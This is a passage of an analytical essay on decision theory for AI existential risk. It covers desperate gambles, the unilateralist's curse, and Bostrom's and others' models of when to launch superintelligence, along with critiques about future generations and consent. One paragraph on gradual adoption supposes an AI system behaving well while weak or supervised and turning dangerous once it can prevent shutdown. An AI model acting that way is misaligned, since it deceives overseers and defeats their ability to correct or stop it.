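The prices fit the fourfold pattern. Students would pay only $12.60 to avoid a gamble with an average loss of $16, which suggests that they preferred the gamble to a certain loss of $16. But when the other group could choose a certain loss of $16 instead of the gamble, most did, and overall that group's choices looked nearly random. In a follow-up with 32 new students, about three-quarters named a price below $16 for the likely loss, yet half of those chose the certain loss when offered it.

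Harbaugh and colleagues offer several explanations. Pricing a gamble is unfamiliar, and students may start about halfway between the best and worst results and adjust too little, which would produce the pattern even if they had no taste for risk. They also cite Laury and Holt, who found that people sought risk when losses were imaginary but were risk-neutral when losses were real. So a likely loss does not reliably make people seek risk, at least when the sum is $20.

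Under expected utility theory, a taste for risk makes no difference when the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, because the best plan is the one that makes survival most likely. A taste for risk does matter when choosing between a certain sacrifice, such as accepting a bad peace or abandoning a profitable technology, and a gamble on keeping everything.

Some people gamble in a losing position because someone else will pay if they lose. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*. Consider a bank that owes its depositors 100 but has assets worth only 90. If it closes now, the owners get nothing. Its managers could instead make loans with a 20% chance of raising the assets to 130 and an 80% chance of reducing them to 50. The owners would then have a 20% chance of keeping 30, worth 6 on average. The depositors, or the government that insures them, would recover 60 on average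 instead of 90. The owners therefore gain from the gamble even though it reduces the expected value of the assets by 24.

Many American savings and loan associations were in this position in the early 1980s, after rising interest rates wiped out their capital. Regulators let many of them stay open, insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money, and some associations grew quickly by making risky loans. The clean-up eventually cost taxpayers more than $100 billion.

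In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the same idea to war. A leader who will lose office if a war ends badly has little more to lose by prolonging it, and a small chance of victory may save him. His soldiers and the civilians around them can still lose a great deal.

### The limits of desperate acts

A threat that would kill everyone differs from a failing bank in that the person who gambles will die with everyone else if the gamble fails. She may sincerely believe that there is nothing left to lose. That belief depends first on her estimate of the risk, and informed people disagree widely about it.

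The philosopher Émile Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation by AI above 95%, while Toby Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These figures cover different periods and conditions, so they are not directly comparable, but they are reason enough not to treat 99% as settled.

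A small doubt about how likely catastrophe is can be enough to rule out a desperate act. Suppose an act would leave humanity with a 5% chance of survival, whatever its chance was before. The act adds four percentage points if the earlier chance was 1%, but removes 45 if it was 50%. It therefore lowers the overall chance of survival if there is more than about an 8% probability that the 50% figure is correct.

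The second limit is that a drastic act can harm other people even when the pessimist is right. Suppose the catastrophe is ten years away and those who survive it live another 40 years on average. A drastic act raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, but carries a 10% risk of starting a war that kills everyone now. In expectation, the higher chance of survival adds 0.4 years to each person's life, while the risk of war subtracts a year. People who care only about their own lives would reject the act, and they would have good reason to resent anyone who took that risk for them. The balance could change if the lives of future generations counted too.

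A reckless act can also make other people's efforts less likely to succeed. Suppose those efforts together give humanity a 6% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Someone then tries a scheme with a 2% chance of working on its own, and if it fails, the distrust it causes halves everyone else's chance. Humanity's overall chance falls to about 4.9%. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if people who understand a danger exaggerate the hope to raise money, nobody will have reason to believe them later, when cooperation might save everyone.

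He also argues that it is pointless to abandon one's ethics for an act that will not save the world anyway. This argument applies to most desperate schemes, but not to an act that really would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, which is worth 80 million expected lives. The better objection to such an act is that a desperate person is in a poor position to know whether it would have that effect.

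The problem gets worse as more people consider acting. If 100 people independently assess a harmful plan, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will want to go ahead. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One reader of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* had a similar worry. The reader thought most people would take Ladish's advice well, but that the few who took it badly could do more harm than the others did good, because it is easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This is only partly reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

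Drastic measures are easier to defend when governments adopt them openly and other people can contest them. Gioino reports that Soares could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if the centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligent AI, and that he compares this to how nations treat nuclear weapons. A government can also act on a wrong estimate, and with more force than any individual. But if it publishes its rule, others have a chance to correct the estimate behind it and to change their own behaviour before anyone acts.

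## How long to delay a risky technology

A government that does not want to ban a dangerous technology can still delay it. Delay gives people more years before the danger arrives, and the danger may also shrink in that time.

### What a year's delay is worth

The first benefit of delay is that people live longer before facing the risk, even if the technology gets no safer. Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of killing everyone on the day someone switches it on, and any survivors will live another 40 years on average, the same as without it. Switching it on today gives each person a life expectancy of 0.4 more years. Waiting a year adds almost a full year to that, while cutting the risk to 98% would add only 0.4 years, so the delay is worth nearly two and a half such cuts.

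Delaying a risky technology by a year is worth more when the baseline risk of catastrophe is high, because the delay gives people an extra year of life only if the catastrophe happens. If the risk is 1%, the delay adds less than four days to each person's life expectancy. A one-percentage-point cut in risk, by contrast, is worth the same at any baseline.

Delay has a downside if the technology would also lengthen survivors' lives, because some people will die of ordinary causes before they can benefit. Suppose survivors would live for 1,400 years on average, and 2.5% of people die each year before the technology is introduced. At 99% risk, delaying by a year adds only about 0.6 years to a person's life expectancy, while cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years.

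Delay also prolongs any other dangers that the technology would have removed. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which could protect humanity from engineered diseases and other new threats if it were safe. He concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks together, and tends to raise it otherwise. This is only a rough guide, because the effect of delay also depends on how fast the risk from AI falls. If that risk is 50% and no amount of research will reduce it, waiting just adds the other dangers.

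An early model on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell looks at changes in risk instead. It calculates how much more dangerous AI would have to become, by arriving some years sooner, to cancel the benefit of spending fewer years exposed to other threats. Its figures come from a conference where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including five percentage points from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, each year of delay adds about a sixth of a point. Delay then lowers the total risk only if a year of safety work cuts AI risk by more than a sixth of a point, or about 3% of the original five points.

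### Binder's rule

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a more general rule that Binder published in 2021. Binder's model weighs the *background risk* humanity faces each year before the launch against the one-off *transition risk* of the launch itself. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would raise the chance of a safe launch by only the same percentage as the yearly background risk.

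Suppose the chance of a safe launch will rise from 50% to 50.5% over the next year, a proportional gain of 1%. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait, because waiting multiplies the chance of a safe launch by 1.01 and the chance of surviving until then by 0.999. If the background risk is 2% a year, they should launch now.

The proportional gain from waiting is the chance of surviving a later launch divided by the chance of surviving a launch now, minus one. The rule therefore strongly favours waiting when a launch now would almost certainly be fatal. If a year's work cuts the transition risk from 99% to 98%, it doubles the chance of a safe launch from 1% to 2%. Waiting is then worthwhile unless other dangers have at least a 50% chance of destroying humanity that year.

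If safety work removes a constant share of the remaining transition risk each year, people should launch when that risk has fallen to

background risk / (background risk + rate of safety progress)

If safety progress cuts the transition risk by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the technology should be launched when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. But a government that cares only about its own survival, and thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would launch when the transition risk is about 9%, exposing everyone to about nine times as much risk from the launch.

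Binder's rule gives value only to reaching safety, not to the years before it. If safety work achieves nothing and the background risk never falls, launching at once is best under the rule, even at 99% risk, because some other danger would otherwise eventually kill everyone. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, that would take about 1,000 years on average. Giving up those years for a 1% chance of safety might make sense if a safe civilisation would last for millions of years. It makes much less sense for people who mainly want to live out their own lives.

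### The surgery analogy

In his own models, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which many of his critics reject, and measures each plan by how long people who are already alive can expect to live.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. Without the operation, she has a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds, she will have many more years in better health. She may want to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she could die before one arrives. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

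The analogy depends on that medical benefit. If survivors would live no longer and no better than they do now, launching would add risk without any benefit, and roulette would be the better comparison.

### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. After a successful launch, he assumes everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

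If launching has a probability *p* of killing everyone, life expectancy after the decision to launch is (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if *p* is below 97.1%. The threshold changes if superintelligence would extend life by less or also improve its quality.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
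| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The option of never launching changes the value of a small improvement. If people had to launch, every percentage point of risk reduction would add 14 years to life expectancy, whatever the initial risk, as the linear result implies. But they can refuse and keep their 40 years. Launching gives them 14 years at 99% risk and 28 years at 98%, so they should refuse in both cases, and going from 99% to 98% is worth nothing. Going from 98% to 97% is worth two years, because launching would then give them 42. Each further point is worth the full 14 years.

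The threshold of 97.1% does not mean that people should launch at 97% risk, since a later launch might be much safer.

### The stopping rule

Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch. Let *m0* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m1* the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and *p* the risk of launching now. Let *r* now stand for the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Bostrom sets *m0* at 1/40 and *m1* at 1/1,400.

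At each moment, a person who is still alive can compare launching now with waiting a little longer. Waiting has two benefits and one cost, which we can express in years of life for each year of delay:

- She lives through the delay itself, which is worth 1.
- The risk falls by *rp*. A successful launch is worth 1/*m1* years to her, so this adds *rp*/*m1*.
- She may die of something else first, with probability *m0*. She would then lose the (1 − *p*)/*m1* years she could expect from a launch, so the cost is *m0*(1 − *p*)/*m1*.

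She should stop waiting when the benefits no longer exceed the cost:

1 + *rp*/*m1* = *m0*(1 − *p*)/*m1*

Multiplying both sides by *m1* and solving for *p* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m0* − *m1*) / (*m0* + *r*)

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Because the risk falls continuously, *r* is about 0.105 rather than 0.10, and the stopping risk is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. When the risk is 50%, each year of delay gains about 75 years and loses 17.5. When the risk has fallen to 19%, the gain and the loss are both about 28 years.

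The starting risk does not appear in the formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not how safe the launch has to be. The table combines the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the stopping risks from the formula.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Stopping risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | never launch |
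| 1% | 69% | none | none | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Slow and fast progress in reducing the risk can both favour an early launch. If the risk barely falls over time, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very quickly, only a short wait is needed. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

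If launching carries a 99% risk of catastrophe, someone who launches immediately can expect to live 14 years, and someone who never launches can expect to live 40. If the risk falls by 10% a year, she should wait about 16 years and launch when it reaches 19%, which raises her life expectancy to about 780 years.

The option to wait also reduces the value of lowering the starting risk. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, cutting the starting risk from 99% to 98% adds only about 1.8 years to life expectancy, compared with 14 years if the launch has to happen now. The gain is smaller because safety work during the wait would have removed about four-fifths of that percentage point anyway, and a third of the people alive today would die before the launch. If the starting risk is 50%, a one-point cut adds about four years.

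The 1,400-year figure affects when to launch much less than it affects the choice between launching now and never launching. With progress of 10% a year, raising the figure to a million years would increase the stopping risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%, while lowering it to 100 years would reduce the stopping risk to 11.5%. Once a successful launch offers several centuries of life, the main concern is living until the launch and surviving it.

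### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then considers people who value a year of life less the further away it is. If they discount future years at 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. This makes a successful launch much less valuable to them, so they should wait longer.

This effect is strongest when progress is slow. With progress of 1% a year and a starting risk of 50%, discounting lengthens the recommended wait from zero to 29 years. With progress of 0.1% a year and a starting risk of 99%, the model's recommended wait is 825 years. At Bostrom's death rate, only about nine people out of today's eight billion would still be alive by then, so in practice this means never launching.

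If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, people should launch sooner. But even an infinitely good life would not justify every level of risk. With progress of 10% a year and a 3% discount rate, nobody should launch while the risk is above 34%, because a short wait would still improve their chance of reaching that life. When life after the launch would be much better than life now, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner instead of later.

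Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Bostrom models this caution by valuing each extra year less than the one before. In his main version, a life twice as long is only about 1.67 times as good, which is consistent with health economists' estimates. But those estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans and may not apply to people who could live for centuries.

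The table shows how these changes affect the wait when progress is 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 13.2 years |
| Extra years are worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.4 years |

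The waits change by a few years at most, which supports Bostrom's claim that his basic result is robust. But these variations change only the assumptions about people's preferences, and the results are more sensitive to assumptions about how quickly people die and how safety improves.

### Testing the death rate

A constant death rate of 2.5% gives people the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths early. About 200 million people would die in the first year, whereas the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now.

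The stopping rule depends on the death rate at the time of the decision, because more people die during each year of waiting. With a death rate of 0.8% and progress of 10% a year, the stopping risk is at first about 6% rather than 19%. It then rises as today's people grow older. If their death rate increases by 3.6% a year, they still have 40 years left on average, but they should wait longer than they would if the rate were constant. Bostrom does not make this calculation, which applies his formula to a changing death rate.

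| Starting risk | Constant death rate of 2.5% | Death rate rising from 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | wait 8 months, launch at 19% risk | wait 8 years, launch at 8% risk |
| 50% | wait 9 years, launch at 19% risk | wait 15 years, launch at 11% risk |
| 99% | wait 16 years, launch at 19% risk | wait 20 years, launch at 12% risk |

The correction matters most when the starting risk is moderate. At a starting risk of 20%, the recommended wait increases from eight months to eight years, and the risk at launch falls by more than half.

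Bostrom does not reconcile the two death rates, but he does find that people could reasonably wait longer if a medical breakthrough greatly reduced deaths before the launch. If ageing slowed by 90% within five years, for example, waiting 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. He also notes that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. If progress is 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should accept a launch at 48% risk under the stopping rule. Someone with a 0.2% chance should wait until the risk is about 1%, so no single date can suit both people.

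### Testing the rate of progress

The assumption that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk is very optimistic when the starting risk is close to 100%. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by a tenth in the first year, to about 89%, the chance of survival rises from 1% to about 11%. Few people who think disaster is almost certain will expect one year of research to do that.

Suppose instead that each year's work raises the odds of survival by 10%, so that progress is steady in log odds. The chance of survival then rises from 1% to only 1.1% in the first year. With Bostrom's original death rate, the best wait increases from 9 years to about 11 if the initial risk is 50%, but from 16 years to about 60 if it is 99%. After 60 years, fewer than a quarter of the people now alive would still be living. Waiting that long would still be better on average for people now alive than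 never launching, because the survivors could gain so much.

People who think disaster is almost certain and people who think the odds are even can agree on the value of a longer life and on the rule for when to stop delaying, yet choose launch dates half a century apart. The best date depends largely on whether a year of research removes a tenth of the danger or only slightly improves very poor odds. There is no track record of making superintelligence safe that could show which is right.

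### Pausing just before the launch

Safety work may also go faster once researchers have the actual system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases, before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves imprecise. In the second phase, AGI exists but is not yet widely deployed, and researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

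In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. After AGI arrives, the annual rate is 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. If the risk is 50% today, the best delay between AGI's arrival and its launch is 1.3 years. The risk falls to 39% when AGI arrives, 27% after the first 0.3 years and 20% at launch. If the risk is 99% today, the best delay is 5.7 years.

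Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could bring AGI forward, and sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 50%, they should build AGI immediately but still pause for 1.3 years before launching it. They would launch five years sooner, at a risk of 26% instead of 20%.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress being just as large if AGI arrives early. It might be smaller, since researchers would have had five fewer years to develop the methods they need. The recommended pauses also closely follow the assumed phases of safety progress. Pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur across the eight scenarios because progress is assumed to slow at those points. If rapid progress lasted three years instead, a three-year pause might be justified.

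The danger of waiting could change when AGI arrives. If early systems helped people make weapons or start wars, a long pause would become more dangerous. In the scenario above, with a 99% starting risk, doubling the death rate after AGI arrives shortens the best pause from 5.7 years to 1.3. If the death rate fell to 1/1,400 instead, the best pause would be about 15 years, or 31 years for people who discount the future by only 1.5% a year.

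*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also weighs the benefits of a pause against the danger during it. An extra month of research makes later development safer, but the lab and everyone else remain exposed to existing hazards in the meantime. The benefit is larger if the lab devotes more of its resources to safety during the pause, provided this speeds up learning. In the simplest version of the model, the lab then continues exactly as it would have without the pause. This assumption fails if the supply of computing power keeps growing, because the lab will have more of it when it resumes and may advance faster than before.

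### Waiting for information

Delay is valuable because it makes the technology safer. It can also give people time to learn how safe the technology already is, which is useful only if what they learn might change their plans.

Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% or a 95% risk of killing everyone, so the overall risk is 50%. The system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its true risk. If it passes, it is probably the safer kind, and the overall risk falls to 9.5%. If it fails, the overall risk rises to 90.5%.

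If people must launch now or never, this test is worthless when a successful launch would give them 1,400 years. They should then launch at any risk below 97.1%, and the risk is below that whether the system passes or fails. But if a successful launch would give them only 60 years, they should launch only at a risk below 33.3%. Without the test, they would not launch and would live for 40 years. With it, they would launch after a pass, which gives them about 54 years, but not after a fail, which leaves them with 40. Their life expectancy before the test is therefore about 47 years, so the test is worth seven years to each person.

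When people can also postpone the launch, they can respond to a failed test by continuing to work. Bostrom models this by supposing that the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work reduces the risk over time, and researchers test the system again each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. People use the results to decide whether to launch or keep waiting.

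He compares this policy with the best pause that people could fix in advance without any tests. Testing increases expected utility in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4% in each. It can lead to a longer or a shorter pause:

- In one scenario, tests increase the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.
- In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but increase the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing.

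Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. His tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He also warns that tests help only if the people in charge will let the results affect their decision. A company that will launch on a fixed date whatever the tests show gains nothing from testing.

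### Using a technology gradually

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds permanently. Other economic models cover technologies that people can adopt slowly or stop using, and that remain dangerous while in use.

In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

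In a simple version of Jones's model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Turning it off stops both the growth and the risk. Each year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of losing everything is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. Another year of AI is then worthwhile, because the 10% gain is larger. As people become richer, however, they value their lives more and extra consumption less. They should turn off the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

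| How people value extra consumption | Best time to run the AI | Total risk of extinction | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is equally good (logarithmic utility) | 40 years | 33% | 55 times the starting level |
| Each doubling is half as good as the last | 4.5 years | 4% | 1.6 times the starting level |

The first group would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while the second would stop after a few years. If the yearly risk were 2%, neither group should start. A small improvement in safety could therefore change the best decision from never using AI to using it for decades.

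Jones also allows for AI to reduce the death rate, and Bostrom reports that this greatly increases the total risk people should accept. As people get richer, extra consumption loses value in a way that extra years of life do not. This helps explain why such large gambles are worth taking in Bostrom's models, where AI could lengthen lives as well as make people richer. Houlden (2024) has extended Jones's model to cases where a pause makes AI safer, which brings it closer to Bostrom's.

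In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that can raise productivity in many parts of the economy but might also cause a disaster. Society learns about that danger over time. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage from a disaster would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because more would be lost if it went wrong. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they might cause will tend to adopt the technology too quickly.

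People can learn a lot about a technology's risks from cautious, limited use. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, such use has a 30% chance each year of causing an accident that reveals the problem. After five years without an accident, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 4%, and after ten years to 0.7%.

But this works only if people can survive the accident that reveals the danger, and if limited use is a fair test of full use. A system might behave well while it is weak or closely supervised, and become dangerous only when it has enough power to stop anyone from turning it off. In that case, ten years without an accident would do little to lower the 20% estimate.

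## Whose lives count in the case for speed or delay

People who die this year cannot benefit from a technology that arrives next year. If it would have saved them, their deaths count against delaying it. Some people who want AI to advance quickly compare these deaths directly with the risk of catastrophe.

### The break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would lose 62 million lives. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk that all eight billion people die saves 80 million lives in expectation, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it cut that risk by about 0.8 points.

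This figure is right only if the launch would almost certainly have succeeded, because a failed launch would have killed the same people. At a 99% risk of failure, launching at once would have saved an expected 620,000 of them, or only one in a hundred.

| Risk of launching now | Expected lives lost by waiting a year | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 million | 0.77 points |
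| 50% | 31 million | 0.39 points |
| 99% | 620,000 | 0.008 points |

In every row, the year of delay has to multiply the chance of survival by about 1.008 to be worthwhile. The popular figure overstates the loss from delay a hundredfold when the technology is almost sure to kill everyone.

The calculation also assumes that the technology would prevent these deaths at once. But if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would make every stage a year late, and the extra deaths would still add up to about 62 million. The total falls if the technology would never prevent some of the deaths, if many people could not get the treatments, or if ordinary medicine would have found those treatments anyway. If only half of the deaths are preventable, for example, the 0.8 points become 0.4.

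Finally, the calculation counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If the technology would have given each of them ten more years, a year's delay loses 620 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years in total, so the delay saves as many years as it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. Counting deaths equally makes more sense if the technology would reverse ageing, since a 90-year-old and a child would then both lose centuries by dying.

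### Astronomical waste

The break-even calculation is based on the person-affecting view. The impersonal view also counts the future lives that delay prevents, which makes the losses much larger. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagined humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds could run on computers, it would prevent about 10^29 lives.

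Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Extinction would lose the whole future, not just the years lost to a delay. If civilisation could last a billion years, one percentage point more chance of survival is worth about 1% of that time, or ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

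The acceptable delay is even longer when catastrophe is almost certain. Cutting the risk from 99% to 98% doubles the chance of having a future, so it would be worth giving up as much as half of that future, or 500 million years out of a billion. These figures depend on survivors having a very long future, which Thorstad's models call into question. If humanity could expect to last only 500 years, cutting a small risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about five years.

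According to the wiki entry *astronomical waste*, later writers usually use Bostrom's phrase to mean the loss from extinction, whereas his title refers to the loss from delay.

At the end of the paper, Bostrom turns to the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each person's life. He ranks that loss roughly with world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. But he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Someone who cares about existing people then has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before space is settled, which is a reason to value speed.

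### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops that last argument. It reaches a different conclusion from *Astronomical Waste* mainly because it leaves out everyone who might be born later.

If the risk starts at 99% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is after 16 years, at 19% risk. If we count a billion years of future life and assume that nothing else threatens humanity, it is best to wait about 175 years, until the risk is around one in 100 million. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the best time to launch under Binder's rule is after about 44 years, at roughly 1% risk.

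The paper leaves the impersonal view for future work. Bostrom has since told critics that he planned to include an analysis from that view but left it out to keep the paper from getting even longer, and that he may never write it. He treats the person-affecting view as one part of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral theories are represented, and does not claim that it is correct or that he would endorse it overall. He thinks it is useful to work out what each theory implies before combining them.

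Bostrom's critics reply that leaving out future people settles the question in advance. Any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk everything on a slim hope of immortality, and if one had, there might be nobody alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction a kind of "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by attributing them to an assumption. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. Bostrom accepts that people may quote the paper without its qualifications, but says this happens to much of his work.

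Even modest concern for future generations changes the result considerably. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could extend the wait in the 99% case above from 16 to about 26 years. This would lower their life expectancy from 780 years to about 700, and the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Near the best date, waiting a little longer barely reduces existing people's life expectancy, while the risk continues to fall.

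### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote on the 97% threshold from his simplest model, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One critic took this to mean that the model would equally favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

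Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. His later models add other considerations, such as caution about risk. He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to advance. And even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance beforehand, the outcomes would be very unequal, and many people care about that.

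The critic answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic model is when the risk reaches 32%.

Bostrom is right about unequal outcomes, because a shared threat never sacrifices some people for others. But the comparison still shows that a rise in average life expectancy cannot justify a launch by itself. The average is the same whether a third of people die or there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies, and only the second could leave no one to carry on.

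The models also treat death as the worst possible result. Some critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%.

### What people want and whether they consent

Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being, not what they want. He doubts that ordinary people, if asked, would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd. One could answer that people misjudge what they want, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to gamble with their lives on that basis. His prediction is a guess, though it fits the common reluctance to stake one's life on a coin toss.

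Many people care more about their children than about themselves. Bostrom grants that this favours a later launch, since children can wait longer, but points out that people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait as long. He thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out.

That answer does not cover a wish for humanity to continue, because few people have an opposite wish to balance it. Bostrom concedes that this wish would need a separate analysis. But he argues that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than to benefit all possible future people equally. They spend much less on preventing climate change than on services for people alive today, and they leave large debts to later generations. Critics reply that people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

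The evidence on public attitudes is mixed. In experiments by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, people asked a simple question about extinction did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors. More people did when the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences.

Häggström's other main demand is informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone builds it. He calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist".

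Bostrom does not seem to have answered Häggström directly, but he has replied to a similar complaint about the surgery analogy. He says that a patient makes the final decision about her operation, and an analysis of the risks can help her make it. Likewise, someone can study the effects of launching AI at different times without deciding who should choose the launch time. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is far from ideal.

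This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but the analogy still fails when someone has to decide, because a patient can choose a risky operation while the person in the next bed refuses, whereas nobody can launch a superintelligence for volunteers alone. A majority that votes to wait likewise decides for people who would have taken the chance but will die before the launch. Häggström's rule would at least require whoever wants to impose a risk of extinction to persuade most of the people who would bear it.

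### Priority to the old, the sick and the poor

Many ethicists give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because people who are sick, old or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them cannot wait.

Suppose a tenth of people have a 10% chance of dying this year, the rest have a 0.2% chance, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year. Bostrom's stopping rule then allows a launch at about 9% risk if everyone counts equally, or about 15% if the people close to death count twice as much.

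*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that shorter life expectancy favors an earlier launch for poor countries, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The lower average age in poor countries narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it.

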